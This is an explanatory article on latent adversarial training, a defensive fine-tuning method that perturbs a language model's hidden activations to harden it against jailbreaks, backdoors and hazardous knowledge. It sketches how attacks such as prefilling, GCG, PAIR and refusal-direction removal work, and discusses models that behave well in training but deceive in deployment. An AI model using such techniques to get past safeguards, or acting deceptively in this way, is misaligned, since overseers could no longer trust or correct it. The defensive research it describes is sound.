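# Latent adversarial training: making language models safer by perturbing their hidden activations

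## Activations, adversarial training and where the method came from

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a way of fine-tuning a neural network, which means training it further after its main training. An adversary, which is a search procedure used only during training, alters the numbers that the network computes internally, and the network learns to give the desired output anyway. Researchers first applied the idea to image classifiers, mostly to improve accuracy. Since 2024 researchers have used it to make large language models safer by making them harder to trick into harmful answers and by removing hazardous knowledge and secretly planted behaviour.

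### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To write a sentence, the software picks a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Between input and output, a language model works only with vectors, which are lists of numbers. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's word vector or embedding. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and about 768 numbers per token as typical sizes for a small model. The model also adds a vector that marks the token's position in the text.

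These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a correction and adds it on, so that at layer $\ell$, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

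$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

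The residual stream is a convenient place to perturb a model because each layer adds to it. A vector added at layer 8 stays in the sum and reaches every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

The numbers that a layer computes for each token are its activations, or latents, which give latent adversarial training (LAT) its name. LAT is easier to describe if we split the model in two at a chosen layer. The first part, $f$, turns the text $x$ into activations at that layer, and the second part, $g$, turns those activations into the output, so the whole model is $g(f(x))$. For a prompt of $s$ tokens and a residual stream of width $d$, $f(x)$ is a table of $s \times d$ numbers. For example, a 30-token prompt in a model of width 4,096 gives 122,880 numbers. The split is only notation and doesn't change the model, so it can fall at any layer, including right after the embedding.

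### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is older than the language models discussed here. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that alterations too small for a person to notice could change an image classifier's answer. The classifier labelled every picture in one altered set an ostrich. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time when random noise made the digits almost unreadable to people, but 0% of the time after much smaller changes chosen by optimization. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast way to generate such inputs and trained networks on them.

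The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With the model written as $g(f(x))$, it is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \Big].$$

The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the desired output $y$, and $\delta$ is the perturbation the adversary adds to the input. The inner maximization searches for the $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights $\theta$ to keep the average loss over the training examples low under these perturbations. In code, the maximization is a loop nested inside the minimization loop.

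The budget $\epsilon$ keeps the contest meaningful, since an adversary with no limit could replace the input altogether. LAT for language models usually measures the size of $\delta$ by its L2 norm, which is ordinary length: square every entry, add the squares, take the root. All perturbations no longer than $\epsilon$ form a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original point. (Mądry and colleagues used a different norm, which caps the change to each pixel separately.)

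Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual method for the inner loop. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Move $\delta$ a small distance in that direction.
3. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it back to length $\epsilon$.

The third step is the projection. If the budget is 6 and the perturbation has grown to length 8, the projection multiplies every entry by 6/8. A budget of 6 is realistic. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a LAT run with an L2 budget of 6.0 and 16 rounds of PGD. The word "descent" in PGD comes from optimization, where people usually minimize, but the adversary here maximizes its objective.

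If the outer loop could push the loss close to zero for every allowed perturbation, no allowed attack would work. But PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so a low loss in training doesn't guarantee this. Mądry and colleagues checked by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence for small image classifiers, but it doesn't show that PGD comes close to the worst case in a language model. The defence was also far from complete on images. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, classified 46% of them correctly against the strongest attacks they tried.

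### The trouble with text

Gradient attacks work by making small changes to continuous values, such as the brightness of a pixel, but text is made of discrete tokens. Someone who wants a real adversarial sentence therefore has to search over substitutions of words or characters. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) also point out in *FreeLB* that, without human checkers, it is hard to know whether the altered sentence still means the same thing, and so whether the original label still applies.

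Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, got around this by perturbing the word vectors instead of the tokens. Word vectors are continuous, so gradients can still be used to find the perturbations. Miyato et al. had to normalize the vectors, because otherwise the model could have defeated the adversary simply by making them so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered.

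A perturbed word vector generally doesn't correspond to any word, so no user could type it. Miyato and colleagues therefore concluded that their method was no longer a defence against attackers, and they proposed it only as regularization, a way to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Zhu and colleagues instead called the word-vector adversary strictly stronger than a textual one, since it can make changes that text cannot. That seems too generous, because it holds only if perturbations are allowed to be large enough to reach from one word's vector to another's, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately kept theirs small to preserve the meaning of the sentence.

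Deeper activations are continuous too, so the same trick works there. LAT keeps the min-max problem and moves the perturbation: $g(f(x+\delta))$ becomes

$$g(f(x)+\delta).$$

When the cut falls right after the embedding, the result is embedding-space adversarial training.

### From image classifiers to language models

Training against perturbed hidden layers dates back to the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues that introduced adversarial examples. They trained a small digit classifier this way and got its error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using a standard penalty on large weights and around 1.3% using dropout, another common regularizer. They saw improvement only when they generated adversarial examples for the output of each layer, and examples for the higher layers seemed more useful than those for the input. They called these observations preliminary and left a systematic comparison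 for later.

In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2017) reduced the computation enough to make the idea practical for large networks. At each layer, they stored the gradient from the previous batch of images and used it to perturb the current batch, rather than running an inner loop. Since the previous images mostly belonged to other classes, the stored gradients tended to push toward a wrong answer. The method raised the accuracy of the classifier AlexNet on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, from 56.1% to 59.2%.

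This method was meant to improve accuracy. It also made the network more robust, but less so than ordinary adversarial training did. On CIFAR-10, under the largest input perturbation tested, the network trained with perturbed hidden layers scored 68.4%, compared with 77.1% for one trained on perturbed inputs and 34.7% for one with no adversarial training. So perturbing hidden layers does not necessarily protect a network against perturbed inputs better than training on such inputs does.

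Kumari, Singh and colleagues introduced the name "latent adversarial training" in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019). They attacked the hidden layers of image classifiers that had already been through Mądry-style adversarial training, and found that these layers were fragile even though the networks resisted attacks on the input. They then fine-tuned the networks briefly against perturbations of both the input and one hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, two passes over the data raised accuracy under PGD attack by about 6.5 points, to 53.84%, and slightly raised accuracy on clean images.

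Their controls make the result convincing. The same amount of extra input-level adversarial training gave 47.12%, and random noise in the hidden layer gave 46.99%, so neither longer training nor noise explains the gain. The size of the gain is less certain, because the published figures are for whichever layer did best on each dataset. The gain also varied between datasets. It was under half a point on handwritten digits, and on a subset of ImageNet it came with a loss of about two points on clean images.

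Language researchers meanwhile stayed with word vectors, and with accuracy as the aim. They had a good reason. In vision, adversarial training tends to cost accuracy on clean images, as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet by Zhu and colleagues' account, while in language it tended to help. Three methods from 2019 and 2020 show the pattern:

- Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, fine-tuned models with a penalty on how much the output changed when the word vectors moved slightly. For BERT, an early Google language model, accuracy on a small test of logical inference went from 63.5% to 71.2%. On a much larger test of the same kind it gained only about a point. SMART also restrains how far each update can move the model, so the adversary can't take all the credit.
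- FreeLB dealt with cost. An inner loop of $K$ steps needs $K$ forward and backward passes through the network, where ordinary training needs one. Zhu and colleagues noticed that each of those passes also yields a gradient for the weights almost for free, and they accumulated these instead of discarding them. BERT's average on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4.
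- Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, extended the approach to pre-training, with a method called ALUM that took a single PGD step. Each adversarial training step took about 1.5 times as long. On a reading-comprehension test BERT's score went from 88.5 to 90.8, and an ordinary BERT given roughly the same training time reached 89.6.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) combined the two lines of work in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They perturbed the residual stream of language models with up to 7 billion parameters (trained weights). The closest precedent they knew of was a 2023 study by Kitada and Iyatomi, which perturbed attention in much smaller models. Their purpose also differed from that of earlier work, because they wanted to fix failures that a developer has not found yet.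 Two kinds of failure recur throughout the literature on LAT.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Examples include persuasive text, assigned personas, requests in languages with little training data, and strings of gibberish. A backdoor, which some papers call a trojan, is implanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An attacker can implant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data.

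Miyato and colleagues had set defence aside as a goal because no attacker can send a perturbed word vector. Casper and colleagues accepted that premise but still used perturbations for defence. They state that an attacker with access to the activations is not the threat they have in mind. They use the perturbations to stand in for inputs that nobody thought to test, in the hope that a model which withstands the perturbations will also withstand those inputs. Their adversary was untargeted, so it only pushed the model away from the desired output.

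In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced the version of LAT that most later work on language models builds on. Their adversary was targeted, meaning that it pushed the model toward a specified bad output. They added LAT to existing training methods, including refusal training and unlearning. Refusal training is fine-tuning that makes refusals to harmful requests more likely and harmful answers less likely. Unlearning trains a model to lose specific knowledge. It began as a way to erase the influence of private or copyrighted data, but in language models it is increasingly meant to remove dangerous capabilities. The journal version, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2025), appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

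Two papers from 2026 build on the method. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* proposes a more efficient form of LAT that avoids updating all of a model's weights. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* applies targeted LAT to statements from a personality questionnaire, with an adversary that pushes the model to agree with the undesirable ones.

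## When to train against perturbed activations instead of inputs

Training against perturbed activations is justified for failures that testers can't trigger by typing text, even though users can't set a chatbot's activations directly.

To find out whether a model ever does something catastrophic, a developer would normally search for inputs that trigger the behaviour, then train on whatever the search finds. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{141}$ different 30-token prompts. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a search thorough enough to catch every catastrophic behaviour might be prohibitive. For some failures, no amount of searching will find the input that triggers them.

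### A trigger nobody can type

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) retells the usual example, which comes from Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody had published when Hubinger wrote. Suppose a model behaves well on every input except those that contain these primes. The model can easily recognise such an input by multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048, but an adversary working with inputs has to find the primes, which is infeasible. The bad behaviour therefore never shows up in training and no update removes it, but it can still appear once somebody publishes the primes.

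That model is contrived. Hubinger's broader category, conditions that are easier to check than to produce, matters more. In a more ordinary case, a model trained on web text could treat a late enough date as a sign that training is over. A tester can type a future date but can't supply the real news that would accompany it. Backdoors have the same structure, since the person who has to remove one doesn't know the trigger that whoever implanted it chose.

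### Relaxing the adversary's task

Christiano's goal in his 2019 post *Worst-case guarantees* was a model that never behaves unacceptably, even on inputs unlike its training data. Not all bad behavior counts as unacceptable. In Hubinger's account, an honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. The standard has to be low enough that meeting it on every input doesn't make the original task much harder.

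To deal with inputs that nobody can produce, Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe an input instead of supplying one, for instance "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. Christiano wanted the adversary to be able to find a pseudo-input easily whenever there is one on which the model misbehaves, but he also wanted it to be easy enough for a good model to behave well on all of them. These aims can conflict. If the adversary may describe "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", every model fails, including the good ones.

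Hubinger replaced the hard line between permitted and forbidden descriptions with a probability. In simplified notation, the adversary looks for the description $\alpha$ that maximizes

$$P(\text{a deployment input fits } \alpha) \times P(\text{the model behaves unacceptably} \mid \text{the input fits } \alpha).$$

A far-fetched description then barely penalizes the model, because hardly any real input fits it. The hard part is now estimating the second factor, since nobody can run the model on an input they can't produce. Hubinger's plan relied on an overseer with a good view of the model's internals to make this estimate. He concluded that the approach was unlikely to work without such transparency.

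### The Agent and the Surgeon

Jermyn (2022) proposed a much more practical relaxation in *Latent Adversarial Training*. Here the adversary doesn't describe an input at all. It edits the activations that an ordinary input has produced. Jermyn calls the model in training the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. Each round has three steps:

1. The Agent processes an input, which gives a set of activations and an output.
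2. The Surgeon, with access to all of this, searches for a change to the activations that makes the Agent do badly on its loss.
3. The training procedure updates the Agent's weights on that loss, treating the Surgeon's change as a constant.

Image researchers were already using this inner and outer loop, but Jermyn added a safety argument for it. The RSA-2048 model must contain one or more activations that record whether the factors have appeared. The Surgeon can change those activations without knowing the factors, which makes the Agent misbehave on an ordinary prompt during training, when an update can correct it. Jermyn compares the edits to intrusive thoughts, which the Agent can't prevent but can learn not to act on.

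Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be simple, more like a fuzzer (a program that feeds altered data to software to see what breaks) than a second large neural network. A complicated Surgeon might learn goals of its own, which it could then write into the Agent. PGD is easily simple enough, since it consists of gradient steps and a rescaling. The Surgeon also needs limits on where and how much it edits, because without them it can always make the Agent fail.

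### What passing the test would prove

Let $R$ be the set of all activations that some input can produce at the chosen layer, and let $S$ be the set from which the adversary may choose. Let $B(h)$ measure how badly the model behaves when its computation continues from activations $h$. If $S$ contains all of $R$, then

$$\max_{x} B(f(x)) = \max_{h \in R} B(h) \le \max_{h \in S} B(h).$$

The worst case over the larger set $S$ is at least as bad as the worst case over inputs. So if nothing in $S$ causes a failure, no input does, including inputs that nobody could have found. In mathematics this is called a relaxation. Removing some constraints from a hard problem gives an easier one, whose answer bounds the answer to the original.

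LAT doesn't meet the conditions of this argument. Its $S$ is a collection of small balls, one around the activations of each training example, and nothing ensures that $R$ lies inside them. The activations for a prompt that contains the factors of RSA-2048 could be far from those for any training prompt.

A larger perturbation budget would cover more of $R$, but it would also include more states that no input produces. Casper and colleagues note that the mapping from one layer to the next typically doesn't reach every possible state. With text, there are finitely many prompts of a given length, while activations vary continuously, so $R$ is a set of separate points in a space that may have over 100,000 dimensions. A failure between those points may never matter to a user, and training the model to behave well there too can worsen its performance on ordinary prompts. Casper and colleagues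 think the method is promising because of these extra states, which may make up for inputs that testers missed. Both effects are possible, and the argument alone doesn't settle which is larger.

The search can also fail, since PGD can miss a harmful perturbation well inside the budget. Withstanding the adversary is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a model is safer on unseen inputs. Casper and colleagues suggest that LAT may support stronger assurances in high-stakes uses because latent attacks are a relaxation of input attacks. The inequality gives that assurance only if someone also shows that $S$ covers $R$ and that the search missed nothing, and they show neither.

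### Objections from Jermyn's readers

Several commenters on Jermyn's post doubted that the switch would be so easy to flip. One imagined that the activation recording the RSA-2048 factors is very large when they are present and very small otherwise. A Surgeon that may change each activation only slightly can't flip this switch directly, so it has to make small changes to the many activations that feed into the switch. Perhaps the only changes that work are ones that imitate the real factors, in which case the Surgeon would still have to factor the number.

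The commenter proposed a total budget, which lets the Surgeon make a few large changes or many small ones. The L2 budget now common in LAT works this way. For example, a budget of 6 allows one activation to change by 6, or 36 activations to change by 1 each. This helps only if the budget is large enough to flip the switch and the model checks for the factors no later than the perturbed layer. If the check happens in a later layer, the switch doesn't exist yet at the perturbed layer, so the Surgeon has to fake the switch's inputs.

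Another commenter thought that editing the internal state is no easier than finding an adversarial input, which seems too strong as a general claim. Any input that causes bad behavior does so through activations, so an adversary that can perturb activations without limit has at least as many ways to succeed as one that works with inputs. It can also follow gradients, which a search over discrete tokens can't do directly. If the perturbations must be small, the commenter may well be right, as the distant switch example shows.

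Another worry is that LAT might hide the switch instead of disabling it. One reader asked why training wouldn't push the Agent to encrypt its internals, since encryption would also protect the switch from the Surgeon. Someone replied that a model could do this deliberately only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them, which is very hard. But gradient descent could produce encryption without any deliberate action by the model, because it favours whatever lowers the loss. Jermyn accepted that this pressure exists and hoped that training would reach real robustness more easily than encryption.

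The discussion then turned to how strong the Surgeon is. "Encrypted" might only mean slightly beyond what this Surgeon can find, in which case training against a weak Surgeon makes models safe only from weak Surgeons. The reply acknowledged that this can happen and left open whether a Surgeon can be strong enough to find the hidden problems but still be one that a well-behaved model can beat. A reader asked about experiments and got no results at the time, but a comment from years later links to the 2024 papers by Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues. The natural check is to test a trained model on failures that the training adversary never produced.

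Jermyn's post concedes the most important limit for advanced models. Jermyn considered a model past help once it was robustly deceptive, so that it behaved well in training but would not in deployment, and its internals offered no clear target. Jermyn hoped to start early, when deception would probably be a crude circuit that detects training and connects to a switch between good and bad behaviour. The Surgeon could find such a circuit. A commenter pointed out that this assumes deception develops gradually, and wondered whether that would hold for more capable models. Jermyn agreed that it was an assumption, and thought a model assembled from pre-trained pieces could become deceptive more suddenly than one trained from scratch.

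People now apply LAT during fine-tuning, after a language model has learned most of what it knows. If deception took hold during the main training, they would be applying LAT after the period in which Jermyn expected it to work.

### The first test

Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training against differences between development and deployment that nobody can specify beforehand, such as a new kind of attack or an event too rare to appear in testing. This version of the method does not concern deceptive models. Attackers who can reach the activations are not part of this threat either, so withstanding larger perturbations after training shows only that a model has got better at the training exercise. The method should be judged by how the model behaves on real inputs of a kind absent from training.

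They compared fine-tuning with adversarial perturbations of the input (the word vectors, for text), adversarial perturbations of a hidden layer, and equally large random perturbations of that layer. Making a model more robust often lowers its ordinary performance, so they ran each method with several limits on perturbation size and saved models at several points in training. They then plotted ordinary performance against robustness for all the saved models and compared each method's Pareto frontier, the models that no other model from that method beats on both measures.

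LAT did best on images. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet for one pass over the data. They tested it on 18 attacks from a benchmark of 20, leaving out the two that were too similar to the attacks used in training. Every point on the frontier came from LAT, so random noise of the same size doesn't explain the result. LAT's improvement in the area under the frontier was 68% greater than that of input-level training. (This compares two improvements. The area itself didn't grow by 68%.)

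Part of that gap exists because input-level training did badly. Most of its saved models were less robust to the held-out attacks than the network had been beforehand. The benchmark's creators had found that input-level training could improve robustness to these attacks, and Casper and colleagues saw this in some runs, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap. Even so, training against one kind of attack can leave a model less robust to others.

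LAT had almost no advantage on text classification. The task was to flag passages that describe a person's injury, using DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer language model. The held-out attacks were passages that people had written to fool such a classifier. LAT at layer 3 improved the area under the frontier by only 1.1% more than training on perturbed word vectors did. It was ahead where ordinary and robust performance were most balanced, but not everywhere else on the frontier. Layer 3 is close to the embedding, so perhaps the two methods were doing much the same thing. A 1.1% gap is a weak reason to prefer LAT, which needs more tuning.

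The third task was closer to what developers of chatbots want. Casper and colleagues took Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable pieces of text. They then trained it further on 10,000 desirable examples only, perturbing layer 4 of 32 in the LAT runs, and looked at whether it forgot the undesirable text. Their measure was the loss on undesirable examples that it hadn't seen, where a higher loss means that the model finds such text less likely. They ran this on two datasets:

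- **BeaverTails**, which labels answers as harmless or harmful. LAT gave a better trade-off than perturbed word vectors, with more forgetting of harmful text for a given loss on harmless text.
- **Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data**, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Here all the methods fell roughly on a single line, so forgetting rejected answers went hand in hand with forgetting preferred ones. Casper and colleagues put this down to the two kinds of answer being very similar, which makes the dataset a poor test of any method.

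Even the BeaverTails result doesn't establish that a chatbot is safer. A model with a higher loss on harmful text might still write such text if asked cleverly, and Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. Their backdoor results were mixed, and in some configurations the training made a backdoor more entrenched.

The comparisons also favour LAT a little, because the researchers tried perturbing several layers and chose one by looking for high ordinary and robust performance. They report that LAT was less predictable and harder to configure than input-level training, and that they had no principled way to choose how large the perturbations could be.

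### Which problems suit the method

LAT makes most sense when a developer can say what the model should do on ordinary prompts but can't list the inputs that make it do something else. The model should also already be capable of the unwanted behaviour, or perturbing its activations can't bring that behaviour out. Refusal of harmful requests meets these conditions, because a chatbot that has learned to refuse can often still produce the harmful answer, and nobody could collect all the phrasings that might elicit it. Backdoors with unknown triggers also qualify, at least in principle. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, lists LAT as a general robustness method.

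If testers already have a good sample of the failing inputs, they should train on those first, which is simpler and doesn't require choosing a layer to perturb or a limit on the size of the perturbations. LAT is also the wrong tool when a model fails because it lacks a fact or a skill. A model that can't do long division, for example, needs better training data, because its errors don't come from a hidden behavior that LAT could suppress. Where a single failure would be intolerable, LAT can reduce the risk but can't justify removing other safeguards. Someone who has a copy of the weights and can edit the activations freely is outside the threat model, since the limit used in training doesn't restrict their edits.

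Developers often know something about a failure without having a full list of the inputs that cause it. For example, a developer may not know which prompt will get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, but know quite well what the explanation would look like. Casper and colleagues couldn't use that knowledge in their experiments, because their adversary only pushed the model away from good outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this as the main gap in untargeted LAT, which provides generic robustness but ignores what developers know about specific failures.

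## Choosing what the adversary aims for

The adversary's objective determines which failures occur during training, and weight updates can only correct those. Researchers have tried adding random noise, pushing the model away from the desired output, pushing it toward a specific bad output, removing the internal signal behind refusals, and searching for many different ways to change the model's behaviour at once. These options differ in how much computation they need and how much a developer has to know about the failure beforehand.

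### Random noise

The simplest option has no objective at all. The training code draws a random vector $z$ and rescales it to the chosen length:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \frac{z}{\|z\|_2}.$$

The model is then trained to give the desired output with $\delta$ added to its activations. This needs only ordinary prompts and desired outputs, and it adds almost no compute to fine-tuning because there is no inner loop.

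Adding random noise requires no assumption about how the model will fail, but because the noise isn't aimed at any failure, it seldom causes one. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, and its component along that direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length. In a residual stream of width 4,096, that is 1/64. If a single direction leads to a harmful answer, noise of length 6 typically moves the activation only about 0.09 along it, whereas PGD can move it the full 6.

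Noise is mostly useful as a control. If a model trained with noise is as robust as one trained against an adversary with the same budget, the adversary's search added no robustness. In the tests by Casper and colleagues, LAT clearly beat this control on images, but not always on text classification.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, used noise as a defence. They first collected cases in which noise at a particular layer turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, and fine-tuned each model for 20 steps to give its original answer despite noise at those layers. They then blended the new weights with the old ones to limit loss of ability.

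On held-out cases, noise produced unsafe answers less often. Averaged over the most fragile layer and its neighbours, the rate fell from 57% to 22% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 29% to 9% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell by one to four points.

Gu and colleagues call the perturbations small, but they rescale the noise to match the activation vector's mean and standard deviation, which makes it exactly as long as that vector. Their main test used the same kind of noise as the training. The result is good evidence that training on noise protects against noise, but weak evidence about jailbreaks, which are text prompts.

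### Pushing away from the desired output

An untargeted adversary searches for the perturbation that makes the desired output $y$ least likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big).$$

For a harmful request, $y$ is a refusal and $L$ is $-\log P(y)$, which grows as the refusal becomes less likely. Training needs the same data as it does with noise, since the developer only has to know what the model should do. The search takes more compute than adding noise, because each PGD step adds a forward and a backward pass.

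An adversary that aims only to stop the model from refusing is rewarded as much for making it write gibberish as for making it comply. Gibberish may be easier to cause, in which case training mostly corrects a failure that no attacker wants.

### Pushing toward a specific bad output

Sheshadri and colleagues give the adversary an undesirable output $\tilde{y}$ to aim for:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

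The outer loop still trains the model toward $y$.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a harmful request: it can refuse, comply or write nonsense. It gives these responses scores of 2, 0 and 0. Within its budget, the adversary can either add 2 to the score for complying or add 3 to the score for nonsense. The softmax function turns the scores into these probabilities:

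| Perturbation | Refuse | Comply | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Add 3 to nonsense (untargeted choice) | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Add 2 to comply (targeted choice) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

The untargeted adversary only tries to lower the probability of refusing, so it picks the perturbation that produces nonsense, which lowers that probability to 0.26, while the other perturbation would lower it only to 0.47. The nonsense perturbation also makes the model less likely to comply than it was with no perturbation. The targeted adversary tries to raise the probability of complying, so it picks the other perturbation.

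The choice of attack also affects the weight update. When the loss is $-\log P(\text{refuse})$, its gradient with respect to the score of each wrong response equals that response's probability. The gradient for complying is 0.04 after the untargeted attack and 0.47 after the targeted one, while the gradient for nonsense drops from 0.71 to 0.06. Targeting therefore makes training push down the score for complying, the failure the developer cares about, more than ten times as hard.

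In a real model, the targeted and untargeted adversaries may often cause the same behavior. If complying is the easiest way for the model to stop refusing, the untargeted adversary will also make it comply.

For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues combine both aims. Their adversary minimizes

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(\text{harmful answer}) - \log\big(1 - P(\text{refusal})\big).$$

In the example, this loss is 1.39 for the push toward complying and 3.65 for the push toward nonsense, so the adversary still picks complying.

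Targeted LAT takes the same amount of compute per PGD step as untargeted LAT, but it needs more data, because each harmful prompt needs a harmful answer as well as a refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues generated the prompts with Mistral-7B, the harmful answers with Zephyr-7B-Beta (a model fine-tuned to be helpful), and the refusals with Llama-2-7B-chat. No person had to write harmful text, but a developer who follows this approach has to be willing to generate and store it.

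The adversary's target can be fairly vague. To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues used general pairs of harmless and harmful answers, and their adversary pushed the model toward the harmful ones. For unlearning, the adversary made the model better at predicting text about the subject the model was supposed to forget.

### The two compared on Llama-3-8B

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two adversaries on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both LAT versions in the table below combine refusal training with perturbations of the word vectors and the residual stream. Each took about nine times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training alone. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The other rows give attack success rates. The figures for trained models are means over three training runs.

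| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With untargeted LAT | With targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 63.6% | 61.3% |
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

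In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording the request. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. AutoPrompt and GCG use gradients to search for tokens to add to the prompt. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and here it also used GCG.

Untargeted LAT reduced general ability almost not at all, while targeted LAT scored 2.6 points lower on MMLU than refusal training. However, targeted LAT gave much better protection against prefilling and GCG. Untargeted LAT did worse against both of these attacks than refusal training alone, despite using nine times the computation. It did better than refusal training against PAIR and the many-shot attack, although its PAIR result was no better than the original model's.

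The three-response example may explain the prefilling result. Prefilling starts the model partway through a harmful answer, so the model resists only if it has learned to make the rest of that answer unlikely. An adversary that mostly causes nonsense gives the model little training in resisting harmful continuations. This is a guess that Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test.

The small differences in the table deserve little weight. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked the grading by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the answers graded as successful attacks could be false positives. But grading errors are unlikely to explain the 30-point gap on prefilling.

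### Removing the refusal direction

Targeted LAT needs harmful answers and an inner loop. For refusals, a shortcut avoids both. It relies on a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, which found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, write the resulting perturbation as a difference between two averages:

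$$\delta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless } x}\,[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful } x}\,[f(x)].$$

In a simplified example, activations have only two numbers, which average (1, 2) for harmless prompts and (5, 2) for harmful ones. Subtracting the harmful average from the harmless one gives (−4, 0). Adding this to a harmful prompt's activations at (5, 3) gives (1, 3). The first number now matches the harmless average, so the model has lost the signal that it should refuse. It still has the information it needs to answer, because the second number, which might record the subject of the request, hasn't changed.

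Two methods from 2025 train a model to refuse even when refusal directions are removed from its hidden activations. ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) removes a single refusal direction. Deep-Refusal removes refusal directions at randomly chosen layers and token positions, so the model trains with refusal partly disabled in many different ways.

To find the direction, a developer needs harmful and harmless prompts, but no harmful answers. The perturbation also takes less compute than targeted LAT's. Chen and colleagues report that it takes one forward pass and 0.24 seconds, whereas targeted LAT needs a forward and a backward pass for every PGD step and takes 0.85 seconds.

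The shortcut relies on the strong assumption that the model fails by not refusing and that one direction controls whether it refuses. It wouldn't help with a backdoor that makes a model insert bugs into code, for instance, because that failure doesn't involve refusal.

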